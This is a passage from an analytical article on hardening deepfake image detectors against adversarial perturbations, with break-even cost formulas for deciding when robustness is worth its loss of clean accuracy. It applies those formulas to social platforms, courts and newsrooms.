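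This entropy is 0 when the detector assigns all the probability to one label and 0.69 when it assigns equal probability to both. Zhang and colleagues found that successful attacks tend to produce unusual entropies. White-box attacks push an image so far past the threshold that the entropy is lower than it is for clean images. Black-box attacks often leave an image close to the threshold, where the entropy is high. TRIM therefore reverses the label if the entropy is below a minimum or above a maximum.

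If the entropy is within bounds, TRIM makes a second copy of the image by blurring it slightly, cropping it at random and mirroring it. The detector classifies the copy, and TRIM measures how far the two predictions differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p$ is the probability of "fake" before the processing and $q$ the probability afterwards, this is

$$D = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

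For CNNSpot and UnivFD, TRIM reverses the label if $D$ is greater than 1. For example, if the detector is 99.9% sure that an image is real, TRIM reverses the label only if this confidence falls below about 37% after the processing.

The second check works only if the detector can still recognise a clean fake after blurring. The blur that Zhang and colleagues used reduces a texture that repeats every two pixels to about 4% of its original strength. CNNSpot tolerates the blur because its training data included blurred images. For FreqNet and NPR, Zhang and colleagues had to leave out the blur and the crop and only mirror the image.

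TRIM is cheap, since it needs no training and at most one extra pass through the detector. It also cost less clean accuracy than the purifiers did:

| Detector and images | Clean, no defence | Clean, TRIM | Worst of six standard attacks | Worst of two adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot, ProGAN | 99.9% | 98.9% | 82.6% | 90.8% |
| UnivFD, ProGAN | 98.8% | 98.2% | 87.6% | 83.8% |
| FreqNet, ProGAN | 95.8% | 93.5% | 61.0% | 69.3% |
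| NPR, ProGAN | 95.7% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 85.8% |
| CNNSpot, GenImage | 95.5% | 89.6% | 73.2% | 73.3% |
| UnivFD, GenImage | 91.8% | 85.2% | 60.3% | 57.8% |
| FreqNet, GenImage | 95.8% | 85.7% | 48.0% | 74.7% |
| NPR, GenImage | 95.4% | 92.0% | 75.9% | 75.9% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 to 3.5 points on ProGAN and 3.4 to 10.1 points on GenImage. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the average accuracy over the six attacks, 92% on ProGAN and 84% on GenImage. The worst case matters more when an attacker can choose the attack, and for FreqNet on GenImage it was slightly below chance.

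### Genuine images with unusual scores

TRIM treats unusual entropy as a sign of attack, but an image that has not been attacked can have it too. The maximum entropy for CNNSpot is 0.1, which corresponds to a confidence of about 98%. If CNNSpot correctly classifies an image as real or fake with 95% confidence, TRIM reverses the label. The limit for UnivFD is looser, at about 71% confidence.

Whether this helps or harms depends on how often the original labels were right. If TRIM reverses the labels of a share $s$ of images, and a share $a$ of those labels were correct, accuracy changes by

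$$s(1-2a).$$

UnivFD lost 6.6 points of accuracy on GenImage, so TRIM must have reversed at least 6.6% of all labels on clean images, and more if some reversals corrected mistakes. For example, reversing 10% of labels lowers accuracy by 8 points if 90% of the reversed labels were right. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the loss divides between false alarms and missed fakes.

The defence is most likely to mislabel photographs unlike those in the training data. A new phone camera or heavy retouching could easily lower a detector's confidence from 99.9% to 95% without changing its label. GenImage's real images come from ImageNet, so the measured losses are a poor guide to the losses on such photographs. An operator could reduce these errors by having people check images with unusual entropies instead of reversing their labels, but would then need the staff to do so.

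Reversing labels did less harm, and sometimes helped, on fakes from unfamiliar generators. Zhang and colleagues trained the four detectors on ProGAN and tested them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without changing the thresholds. TRIM raised FreqNet's clean accuracy by 6.8 points and CNNSpot's by 4.7, which means most of the labels it reversed for those two detectors were wrong. It lowered NPR's clean accuracy by 5.1 points.

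In the same experiment, CNNSpot with TRIM classified 56% of clean images correctly but 100% of images perturbed with PGD. The attack pushes each image away from its true label, so the resulting extreme confidence reveals that label, even when the detector couldn't have worked it out from the clean image. This would catch a forger who used PGD, but a forger who didn't perturb the fake would have a much better chance of avoiding detection. The 100% therefore doesn't measure protection against a forger who can choose not to attack.

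### Attacks adapted to TRIM

Zhang and colleagues also tested TRIM against attacks chosen to evade its entropy check. They used PGD with a budget of only 1/255 and a milder version of C&W, both of which keep the entropy closer to that of clean images. The entropy check alone averaged between 14% and 37% accuracy over the two attacks, depending on the detector and dataset. With the second check added, the average ranged from 57.8% for UnivFD on GenImage to 91.5% for CNNSpot on ProGAN.

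These attacks are only partly adaptive, because neither accounts for the second check. The table gives another reason to doubt their strength. An attack designed to defeat a defence should do at least as much damage as a standard one, but for CNNSpot and FreqNet, at least one standard attack did more damage than both adapted ones on both ProGAN and GenImage.

The tests also do not cover a weakness that TRIM creates. An undefended detector mislabels a fake only if its score crosses the threshold. A smaller change can be enough with TRIM, because it reverses a correct label once the detector's confidence drops below the limit. For CNNSpot, this limit is close to certainty.

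In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods of detecting adversarial examples, which is some reason for caution about TRIM. TRIM may do better because its random cropping makes the second check harder to predict. But the random cropping also means an image near the limit can receive different labels on different runs.

### Kurtosis and other features that are hard to disturb

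A detector could also use features that existing attacks leave unchanged. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, proposed kurtosis, which measures how often a quantity takes extreme values. Their approach involves retraining the detector, but without adversarial examples. For a quantity $X$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the kurtosis is

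$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right],$$

which is 3 for a normal distribution. The quantity of interest here is the strength of the fine wave patterns in an image's noise residual. In a photograph, these strengths come mostly from random sensor noise and are roughly normal. Upsampling in a generator adds a few very strong patterns. If one value in a thousand came from a distribution ten times as wide as the rest, the variance would rise by only 10%, but the kurtosis would rise from 3 to about 27. An attack could therefore make a fake's mean and variance look normal and still leave its kurtosis far too high.

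With one of their detectors, Shahjahan and colleagues measured an average kurtosis of 3.17 in 741 real images and 22.4 in 925 attacked fakes. They included only images that the detector had classified correctly, which probably exaggerates the difference.

D³ is a detector that compares an image's CLIP features with those of a copy cut into shuffled patches. Adding random rotation of the patches, features from the noise residual, and statistics up to kurtosis raised its accuracy on one set of attacked images from 81.9% to 97.15%. Sifat Abdullah and colleagues introduced the attack in 2024. It adjusts the image generator and changes the content of a picture, such as a person's smile, without adding noise to the pixels.

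The new version of D³ scores 97.15% under this attack, but Shahjahan and colleagues don't report its accuracy on clean images, so it may have lost no clean accuracy or a great deal. The original had a clean accuracy of 97.9% on familiar image sources and 86.7% on unfamiliar ones.

Much of the gain may also have come from the training data. The attacked images came from StyleCLIP, a tool for editing generated faces. Shahjahan and colleagues added ordinary StyleCLIP images to the new version's training set, but they tested the original D³ with its published weights, which were trained on other data. The original scored only 80.8% on unattacked StyleCLIP images, slightly less than on the attacked ones. Its low score therefore seems to be due more to the unfamiliar generator than to the attack. On the attacked set that was hardest for the original, it scored 75.2% and the new version scored 92.3%.

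The evidence that kurtosis was responsible is also weak. Accuracy was 85.3% with the mean alone, 79.0% with the variance added, 79.6% with a measure of asymmetry added, and 97.15% with kurtosis. But the last figure is for the complete detector, which includes the noise-residual features. The other three versions probably lacked those features, because Shahjahan and colleagues ran no such comparisons after adding them.

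According to the paper, the new D³ calculates the statistics for each feature from just three values: one from the original image, one from the shuffled copy and one from the noise residual. The kurtosis of any three numbers that aren't all equal is exactly 1.5, so it can't help distinguish real images from fakes. Unless the code differs from this description, something other than kurtosis produced the gain.

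The explanation fits some of the other detectors better, because for those Shahjahan and colleagues calculated kurtosis from many frequency values in each image. They retrained five older detectors this way. Under the most damaging version of Abdullah and colleagues' attack, the original CNNDetection (called CNN-F here) lost 71% of its recall, the share of fakes caught, and the new version lost 15%. The loss for a simpler detector based on frequencies fell from 88% to 10%. Patch-Forensics, which examines small pieces of an image, still lost 59%. These percentages measure only the fall in recall, not how many clean fakes each version caught or how many photographs it flagged.

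The new D³ improved very little against pixel perturbations, with an average precision of 0.873 on the RAID images compared with 0.857 for the original. Shahjahan and colleagues left RAID out of their main evaluation because its perturbations visibly reduce image quality. That is a fair objection to RAID's larger budgets, but the omission leaves little evidence that kurtosis protects a detector against ordinary adversarial examples.

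Shahjahan and colleagues ran a preliminary adaptive test on the frequency-based detector, using fakes whose kurtosis matched that of real images. Recall fell by about 30%. It had fallen by 10%, 17% and 28% under the three versions of Abdullah and colleagues' attack, which did not account for kurtosis, so the adaptive attack did only slightly more damage than the worst of them. Shahjahan and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to confirm the result.

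## How to calculate when hardening is worth its cost

Most of the defences described so far catch more attacked fakes but make more mistakes on unattacked images. Whether they are worth using depends on how common fakes and attacks are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A formula combines these quantities into a break-even attack rate, above which a hardened detector's mistakes do less total harm than a standard detector's.

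### Expected cost per image

Let $\pi$ be the base rate and $q$ the attack rate. A miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$. The detector misses a share $m$ of clean fakes and a share $a$ of attacked fakes, and it flags a share $f$ of real images. If attackers perturb only fakes, the expected cost per image is

$$L = \pi C_m\big[(1-q)\,m + q\,a\big] + (1-\pi)\,C_f\,f.$$

Suppose that hardening raises $m$ by $\Delta m$, raises $f$ by $\Delta f$ and lowers $a$ by $\Delta a$. Subtracting one detector's cost from the other's and dividing by $\pi C_m$ shows that the hardened detector costs less if

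$$q\,\Delta a > (1-q)\,\Delta m + R\,\Delta f, \qquad R = \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_f}{\pi\, C_m}.$$

The left side is the number of misses that hardening prevents, per fake. The right side is the number of misses it adds on clean fakes, plus the extra false alarms converted into an equivalent number of misses. The two sides are equal at the break-even attack rate:

$$q^* = \frac{\Delta m + R\,\Delta f}{\Delta a + \Delta m}.$$

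If the hardened detector also costs more to run, the operator can divide the extra cost per image by $\pi C_m$ and add the result to the numerator.

In an invented example, hardening has these effects:

| | Standard | Hardened | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fakes missed | 2% | 5% | $\Delta m = 3$ |
| Attacked fakes missed | 90% | 30% | $\Delta a = 60$ |
| Real images flagged | 0.5% | 2.5% | $\Delta f = 2$ |

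If a miss costs as much as ten false alarms, the break-even rate depends on the base rate as follows:

| Share of images that are fake | $R$ | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 5% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 99.9 | none |

With a base rate of 1%, a batch of 100,000 images contains 1,000 fakes. Hardening adds 1,980 false alarms, which are equivalent to 198 misses. At an attack rate of 36%, it prevents 217 misses on attacked fakes and adds 19 on clean ones, a net reduction of 198, so it breaks even. With a base rate of 0.1%, the batch contains only 100 fakes. Hardening still adds false alarms equivalent to about 200 misses but can prevent at most 60, so it isn't worthwhile even if every fake has been attacked. In this example, hardening is not worthwhile at any attack rate when fewer than about one image in 300 is fake.

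The share of fakes matters here only because hardening raises the false alarm rate. If hardening raised only the miss rate, the break-even attack rate would be 4.8% for any share of fakes.

### Break-even rates from published accuracies

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, derived a simpler version. They pointed out that researchers usually test classifiers with either no images attacked or all of them, although real attack rates lie in between. If all errors cost the same, hardening pays only when attackers can perturb more than this share of all images:

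$$\frac{\text{loss of clean accuracy}}{\text{loss of clean accuracy} + \text{gain in robust accuracy}}.$$

The result was about 17% for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. For a second family of classifiers, light hardening was best between about 10% and 30%, and stronger hardening above 30%.

The same calculation works for forensic detectors tested on equal numbers of real and fake images. On GenImage, TRIM lowered CNNSpot's clean accuracy by 5.9 points and raised its average accuracy under six attacks by 83.3, so its break-even rate is about 7%. The robust CLIP encoder lowered UnivFD's clean accuracy on ProGAN by 17.8 points and raised its average under three attacks by 27.4, which gives about 39%. The results that Zhang and colleagues report for individual attacks give these rates:

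| Attack | TRIM with CNNSpot, GenImage | Robust CLIP with UnivFD, ProGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 7% | 39% |
| PGD | 6% | 84% |
| C&W | 7% | 19% |
| AutoAttack | 7% | 89% |

TRIM's break-even rate hardly depends on the attack, but the CLIP encoder's rises to 89% under AutoAttack, against which the encoder gains only two points. The columns also use different detectors and images. For the UnivFD detector on ProGAN images, TRIM's break-even rate is below 1%, though stronger adaptive attacks might raise it.

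These rates are shares of all images. If attackers perturb only fakes, and hardening affects accuracy equally on real and fake images, then 7% of all images is about 13% of the fakes.

Published accuracies are not enough to calculate the break-even attack rate at other base rates, because they don't separate misses from false alarms. Suppose that 1% of images are fake, that a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, and that TRIM raises the detection rate for attacked fakes by 83 percentage points. If TRIM's entire loss of accuracy on clean GenImage images came from extra misses, $\Delta m$ would be 11.9 points and the break-even attack rate would be about 12%. If the loss came entirely from extra false alarms, no attack rate would justify using TRIM.

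This problem doesn't affect Mavali and colleagues' results because they compared encoders at the same 5% false alarm rate. This makes $\Delta f$ zero, so neither the base rate nor the cost ratio affects the break-even rate. If the threshold was the same for clean and attacked images, standard UnivFD is best when forgers attack less than 17% of fakes. The encoder hardened at 2/255 is best between 17% and 38%, and the one hardened at 4/255 is best above 38%.

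All these rates depend on the robust accuracy that researchers measured. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduced a comparison in which a defence called adversarial logit pairing was preferable to no defence if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. In the same month, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the defence's accuracy under targeted white-box attack to 0.6%. If the defence adds at most 0.6 points of robust accuracy, losing just one point of accuracy on clean images would put the break-even rate above 60%.

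### Why a collapsed detector has a meaningless break-even rate

The formula also gives a plausible break-even rate for a detector that no longer works. Standard adversarial training lowered CNNSpot's clean accuracy on GenImage from 95.5% to 50.7% and raised its average robust accuracy from 3.5% to 50.2%. These figures give a break-even rate of 49%, which might suggest using the hardened detector when most images have been attacked.

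At that rate, however, both detectors are right about half the time, so the break-even rate is only the point at which the standard detector becomes worse than a coin toss. A program that gave every image the same label would break even with the standard detector at nearly the same rate on this test.

An operator should therefore also compare each detector with using no detector. Labelling every image real costs $\pi C_m$ per image, and labelling every image fake costs $(1-\pi)C_f$. A detector is worth using only if it costs less than both. In the invented example with 0.1% fakes, the hardened detector fails this test even without attacks, because its false alarms alone cost about two and a half times as much as letting every fake through.

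### Setting each threshold by cost

So far, each detector has kept the same threshold at every base rate. An operator would do better to choose the threshold that minimises cost. Let $g_F(s)$ and $g_R(s)$ be the frequencies of score $s$ among fake and real images. Passing images with this score costs $\pi C_m g_F(s)$, and flagging them costs $(1-\pi)C_f g_R(s)$. Flagging is cheaper if

$$\frac{g_F(s)}{g_R(s)} > R.$$

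If this ratio rises with the score, the best threshold is the score at which the ratio equals $R$. With 1% fakes and a miss counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag an image only if its score is at least 9.9 times as common among fakes as among real images. Equivalently, it should flag an image if the probability that it is fake exceeds $C_f/(C_m+C_f)$, or about 9%. That probability has to reflect how common fakes are where the detector is used. A detector trained on equal numbers of real and fake images overstates the probability when fakes are rare.

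*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) applied a similar rule to spam filters, with rewards for correct labels as well as penalties for errors. When the researchers raised the penalty for blocking a genuine message from 10 to 1,000, the filter blocked one genuine message instead of two, but missed 165 of 481 spam messages instead of 94.

If forgers attack a share $q$ of fakes, $g_F$ becomes a mixture of the score distributions of clean and attacked fakes. When attacks succeed completely, the attacked fakes score so far below the threshold that lowering it slightly catches none of them. The threshold should then be the score at which clean fakes are $R/(1-q)$ times as common as real images, which makes it higher than it would be without attacks.

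Another invented example shows how much this matters. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The standard detector gives real images an average score of 0 and clean fakes an average of 3, and it misses every attacked fake. The hardened detector gives clean fakes an average of 2.5 and attacked fakes an average of 1.5. For each detector, the table compares the threshold at which the clean miss rate equals the false alarm rate with the threshold that minimises cost. A miss again costs as much as ten false alarms.

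| Share of images that are fake | Break-even, equal error rates | Break-even, cheapest thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 2% |
| 1% | 66% | 47% |
| 0.1% | none | 90% |

Better thresholds make hardening more attractive in all three cases. When fakes are rare, the operator raises both thresholds, so hardening mainly causes extra misses instead of thousands of extra false alarms. But a break-even rate of 90% has little practical value, because at that point either detector saves less than 2% of the cost of having no detector.

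Operators need a large test set to find the lowest-cost threshold. When 0.1% of images are fake and there are no attacks, that threshold gives the standard detector a false alarm rate of about 0.12%, which is only about one false alarm in a test set of 1,000 authentic photographs.

### How attackers respond

The break-even formula treats the attack rate as fixed, but forgers can change their behaviour when an operator changes detectors. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer alters a message only if getting it through is worth more than the alteration costs. When spammers could add up to 20 harmless words, the ordinary filter missed all 481 spam messages, up from 94 without the added words. A filter designed to account for these changes missed 93 and blocked no genuine messages. This was close to a best case, because the filter was built with information about how the spammers chose their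 words and what they stood to gain.

In a simulation where a spam filter and spammers kept adapting to each other, the filter's performance never stabilized. The filter learned to treat the words spammers used as suspicious, so spammers stopped using them. It then learned to treat those words as harmless, and spammers started using them again. A forensic detector's initial robustness may be just as short-lived if forgers can study the detector.

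Samsinger and colleagues worked out when an attack pays. If success is worth $G$, making the attack costs $k$ and failure brings a penalty $P$, an attacker gains on average only if the chance of success exceeds

$$\frac{k+P}{G+P}.$$

With a gain of 100, a cost of 5 and a penalty of 20, a forger profits on average from attacks with more than a 21% chance of success. The hardened detector in the first example, which misses 30% of attacked fakes, would not deter this forger. If the penalty were 100, perhaps because the forger would lose an established account, the threshold would rise to 52.5%. The hardened detector would then deter the forger, but the standard one still would not.

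Deterrence makes hardening more valuable than the original formula implies. If forgers stop perturbing their fakes and submit them unaltered, the break-even rate is

$$\frac{\Delta m + R\,\Delta f}{a_{\text{standard}} - m_{\text{standard}}},$$

where $a_{\text{standard}}$ and $m_{\text{standard}}$ are the standard detector's miss rates on attacked and clean fakes. In the example with 1% fakes, this lowers it from 36% to 26%. The relevant attack rate is the one that forgers would choose against the standard detector. An operator who measures it after hardening might find no attacks, remove the defence and then see them return.

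Game theory suggests choosing between detectors at random in such cases. In the model in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), the defender must randomise. In the example with the higher penalty, a forger gains nothing on average from attacking if the operator uses the standard detector on a random 37.5% of images and the hardened one on the rest. In Samsinger and colleagues' model, this balance also requires the attack rate to equal the break-even rate. They doubt it would last, because a small change by either side gives the other a reason to abandon it. They expect most attackers to attack whenever they can, since attacks take few resources and are rarely punished.

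Forgers can also exploit the loss of clean accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes for an ordinary mistake. If the outcomes are independent, a forger who submits ten different unaltered fakes has an 18% chance of getting at least one past the standard detector in the first example and a 40% chance of getting one past the hardened detector. Hardening can therefore help forgers who need only one success and can keep trying.

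### Attacks on genuine photographs

Someone may also want to make a genuine photograph look fake, for example to discredit evidence of a crime. Attackers can often alter innocent images, although Dalvi and colleagues assumed that they can't alter innocent items. When Zhang and colleagues attacked both genuine and fake images, the undefended detectors' accuracy fell to about zero, so the attacks must have succeeded on genuine photographs too.

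Let $v$ be the share of real images that someone has attacked, and $\Delta b$ the fall in false alarms on them after hardening. The break-even rate for attacks on fakes becomes

$$q^* = \frac{\Delta m + R\big[(1-v)\,\Delta f - v\,\Delta b\big]}{\Delta a + \Delta m}.$$

Even rare attacks on photographs matter when most images are real. In the first example with 1% fakes, if attackers perturb 1% of the photographs and hardening lowers the false-alarm rate on those photographs by 60 percentage points, the break-even rate falls from 36% to 26%. If attackers perturb 3.2% of the photographs, hardening prevents as many false alarms as it adds.

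Carlini and Farid found it harder to make real photographs pass as fakes than to make fakes pass as real, so $v$ and $\Delta b$ may be small. An operator should measure $\Delta b$ separately, because a detector that labels almost everything real would appear highly resistant to attacks that try to make real photographs look fake.

### Unknown costs and costs to other people

An operator who can't put a figure on each error can turn the calculation around and ask how costly misses would have to be. With a known attack rate above $\Delta m/(\Delta a+\Delta m)$, hardening pays if

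$$\frac{C_m}{C_f} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,\Delta f}{\pi\,\big[q\,\Delta a-(1-q)\,\Delta m\big]}.$$

In the first example, with 1% fakes and a 10% attack rate, hardening is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than 60 false alarms. At a 20% attack rate, the threshold falls to 21. Making this comparison is easier than pricing either error exactly. If the attack rate is below 4.8%, hardening isn't worthwhile however bad a miss is, because it adds more misses than it prevents.

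The answer also depends on whose costs count. An operator may bear most of the cost of missed fakes, while photographers bear the cost of false alarms. Suppose a miss costs as much as 50 false alarms when only the operator's losses are counted, but only as much as 10 when photographers' losses are included. If 1% of images are fake, the break-even attack rate is 11% in the first case and 36% in the second. At an attack rate of 20%, hardening would save the operator money but increase the total cost.

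### Running a standard and a hardened detector together

An operator can also use both detectors. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, averaged the probabilities from a standard and a robust classifier:

$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{standard}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}.$$

Suppose there are two labels and an attack makes the standard classifier certain of the wrong one. The mixture is still right if the robust classifier, which has weight $\alpha$, gives the correct label a probability above $1/(2\alpha)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, that threshold is about 83%. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 or less, no probability is high enough.

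The standard classifier can still correct the robust one on clean images. If the standard classifier is fully confident in the right label, it overrides the robust classifier whenever the robust one has less than 83% confidence in the wrong label. The method therefore works best when the robust classifier has high confidence when it is right, even under attack, and low confidence when it is wrong. One robust CIFAR-10 classifier showed this pattern, with an average gap between its top two label probabilities of 0.77 when it was right under attack and 0.43 when it was wrong on clean images.

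In the full method, called adaptive smoothing, a third network estimates whether each image has been attacked and sets $\alpha$ accordingly. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, the combination reached 85.2% clean accuracy and 38.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The robust classifier alone had about ten points less clean accuracy and four points more accuracy under attack. The standard classifier had 91.4% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. If all errors are equally harmful, the standard classifier is best when fewer than about 14% of images have been attacked, the combination is best between about 14% and 70%, and the robust classifier is best above that. Without the combination, hardening would be worthwhile only above about 27%.

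An attacker can also target the third network. Bai and colleagues tested this with a different robust classifier, which had 37.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. They first trained the third network on a weaker attack, and the combination's accuracy fell to 23.8% under a version of AutoAttack adapted to it. Training the third network on AutoAttack raised this to 32.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.0% to 80.9%.

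A later method, *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), avoids the third network by keeping $\alpha$ fixed and transforming the robust classifier's outputs so that confident answers become more confident and doubtful ones less confident. The transformation has only three adjustable numbers, and neither classifier needs further training. On CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 0.87 points, so the robust classifier alone would be better only if attackers perturbed more than 90% of images.

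These experiments used ordinary photographs of objects. Applying the method to forensics would require a hardened detector that still works. A collapsed detector that gives every image a 50% probability of being fake adds the same amount to both labels, so the mixture always agrees with the standard detector. The robust CLIP encoder would add little robustness against AutoAttack. Adversarially trained face-swap detectors are more promising, if they withstand direct attacks and are less confident when they are wrong than when they are right.

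A simpler combination flags an image if either detector does. In the first example, if the two detectors' errors are independent, the combination misses 0.1% of clean fakes and 27% of attacked ones, with a false alarm rate of 3.0%. When half the images are fake, it costs less than the standard detector even without attacks. When 1% are fake, the extra false alarms raise its break-even rate to 37%, about the same as for the hardened detector alone.

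Sending images on which the detectors disagree to human reviewers could avoid many of those false alarms. If 1% of images are fake and the attack rate is 36%, the images that only the hardened detector flags would include about ten genuine photographs for every fake. Without attacks, the ratio would be about 130 to one, and reviewers would spend nearly all their time on genuine photographs.

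## Three deployments: social platforms, courts and newsrooms, identity checks

To apply the break-even formula, an operator needs a base rate, an attack rate and a value for the harm done by each kind of error. Base-rate figures are scarce, and there is no reliable estimate of the attack rate for any of the three deployments. The calculations below therefore cover a range of attack rates. Ordinary processing is easier to assess, because operators usually know how images reach their detectors.

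### Social platforms

A large platform receives far more images than its staff can review, so even a small false alarm rate affects many people. If users uploaded 100 million genuine photographs a day, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would label a million of them fake. The actual rate can be much higher. On von Stryk and Keuper's smartphone photographs, UnivFD's false alarm rate was 0.2% at one threshold and 39.1% at another.

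A false label mostly harms the person who took the picture. In 2024, Meta put the label "Made with AI" on some genuine photographs, then changed the wording to "AI info" after photographers complained. Those labels were based on metadata that editing software had written into the files, so hardening a forensic classifier would not have prevented them. A classifier's false alarms would do similar harm and might be harder to dispute, because the photographer would have no editing record to point to.

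The base rate of fakes is very uncertain. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports that Hany Farid, who attacked forensic detectors with Carlini in 2020, estimates that half of widely viewed internet content is fake. A platform that checks only its most-viewed posts might start from that figure. The figure is a poor guide to uploads in general, since few uploads reach a wide audience and the estimate is not limited to images.

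Platforms compress nearly every picture, and the break-even formula can show whether augmentation is worth its cost in that setting. The share of fakes that arrive compressed takes the place of the attack rate. In Li and colleagues' tests with training data from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion, the augmented CNNDetection caught 16.3 points fewer clean fakes than plain ResNet-50 but 17.1 points more compressed ones. Counting only missed fakes, augmentation is worthwhile if more than

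$$\frac{16.3}{16.3+17.1} \approx 49\%$$

of fakes have been compressed. On a platform, the share is probably close to 100%.

This calculation leaves out false alarms on compressed photographs, and the two detectors may differ in more than augmentation. Neither is good enough to use, since even CNNDetection missed 83% of compressed fakes. A better choice is a detector that performs well on both kinds of image, such as CuRe, which lost only about one point of accuracy at JPEG quality 50. Running the detector before the platform compresses the image would help only partly, because many users upload pictures that another platform has already compressed.

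Hardening against adversarial examples is harder to justify. The table combines Mavali and colleagues' results for clean and attacked images, at a 5% false alarm rate, to give the share of all fakes that UnivFD would catch with each encoder:

| Share of fakes attacked | Standard encoder | Hardened at 2/255 | Hardened at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 62% | 54% |
| 10% | 59% | 58% | 52% |
| 30% | 46% | 49% | 47% |
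| 50% | 33% | 40% | 42% |

People who post generated pictures for amusement have little reason to attack a detector, so the attack rate across a whole platform may well be below 17%, the point at which a hardened encoder becomes the better choice. The rate could be much higher among fraudulent advertisements, and a platform could use a hardened detector for those alone. The rate may also rise once the platform starts removing or labelling the images that the detector flags.

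The platform's compression would not protect the standard version, whose AUROC stayed close to zero when Mavali and colleagues shrank and compressed the attacked images.

At a false alarm rate of 5%, however, none of the three versions is suitable for automatic labelling when fakes are rare. With no attacks, the standard version would flag 7.5 genuine photographs for every fake it caught if 1% of images were fake, 76 if 0.1% were, and 0.7 if 10% were. With 1% fakes, for example, using the detector is better than using none only if one missed fake does more harm than 7.5 false labels.

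Marks added by image generators could change how platforms weigh robustness against accuracy. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output and requires those who use it to label deepfakes. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), these duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Reed Smith, another law firm, says the grace period concerned the providers' duty to mark content. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out ways to comply, including machine-readable marks. A platform that only hosts other people's pictures is generally neither a provider nor a user of the generator, so Article 50 does not oblige it to run a forensic detector.

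A platform that reads the marks can run its detector on only the unmarked images. Suppose that 1% of uploads are fake, that forgers attack 10% of the fakes, and that marks identify 80% of all fakes, none of them attacked. About 0.2% of the remaining images are then fake, and half of those fakes have been attacked. The encoder hardened at 4/255 now catches the most fakes, but it flags 59 genuine photographs for every fake it catches. Reading the marks therefore strengthens the case for a hardened detector over a standard one, but makes it harder to justify using either.

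Watermarks may identify a much smaller share of content in practice. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told US rulemakers that watermarks differ between companies, so no single method can check all content. She expected these systems to improve but never to become completely reliable.

For a general stream of uploads, the evidence favours training on compressed and resized images and setting a threshold strict enough to keep the false-alarm rate far below 5%. Adversarial hardening makes sense only if the platform has found that attacks are common.

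### Courts and newsrooms

Courts examine few disputed images, and both kinds of error can do serious harm. A missed fake can lead to the indictment of an innocent person, as happened in the US after an informant in Texas gave the government false audiovisual evidence. The government later dropped the case, and the informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. Brinsa points out that nobody has established whether generative AI produced the material, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination exposed it.

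The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the US federal rules of evidence, asked the Federal Judicial Center to survey federal judges on how often litigants challenge images, video or audio as deepfakes. Of the 929 judges who answered the question, 15 had seen such a challenge. Ten of them had seen one in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28 challenges.

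This figure doesn't measure the number of fakes, since one of the challenges the researchers traced concerned a zoomed-in clip of genuine footage and the Texas evidence produced no ruling on authenticity. The survey had a 45% response rate and covered only federal courts. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

A forensic detector in court would mostly examine images that somebody already has reason to doubt. The base rate among them should be much higher than among exhibits in general, though no one has measured it. The next calculation assumes that half of the disputed images are fake. It uses Mavali and colleagues' figures again, and gives the probability that an image is fake after the detector has labelled it real:

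| Share of fakes attacked | Standard encoder | Hardened at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 32% |
| 20% | 33% | 35% |
| 50% | 41% | 38% |
| 100% | 51% | 43% |

The break-even attack rate between these two versions is 28%. Above that rate, a "real" label from the hardened version is more informative than one from the standard version, but neither gives much assurance that the image is real. If every fake had been attacked, a "real" label from the standard version would barely change the judge's estimate of how likely the image is to be real.

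A "fake" label is stronger evidence under the same assumptions. Without attacks, an image that the standard version flags has a 93% probability of being fake. That figure depends on the 5% false alarm rate, which may not hold for the camera or editing software in a particular case. If the false alarm rate were 39%, as it was for UnivFD at one threshold on smartphone photographs, the probability would be 63%.

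There are few enough images for an expert to run both versions of the classifier on each one and investigate any disagreement. The expert can also ask for the original file, which avoids much of the damage from compression, and check where it came from. But this is expensive. CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* warns that a forensic investigation of every disputed item could slow courts drastically and disadvantage people who can't afford experts.

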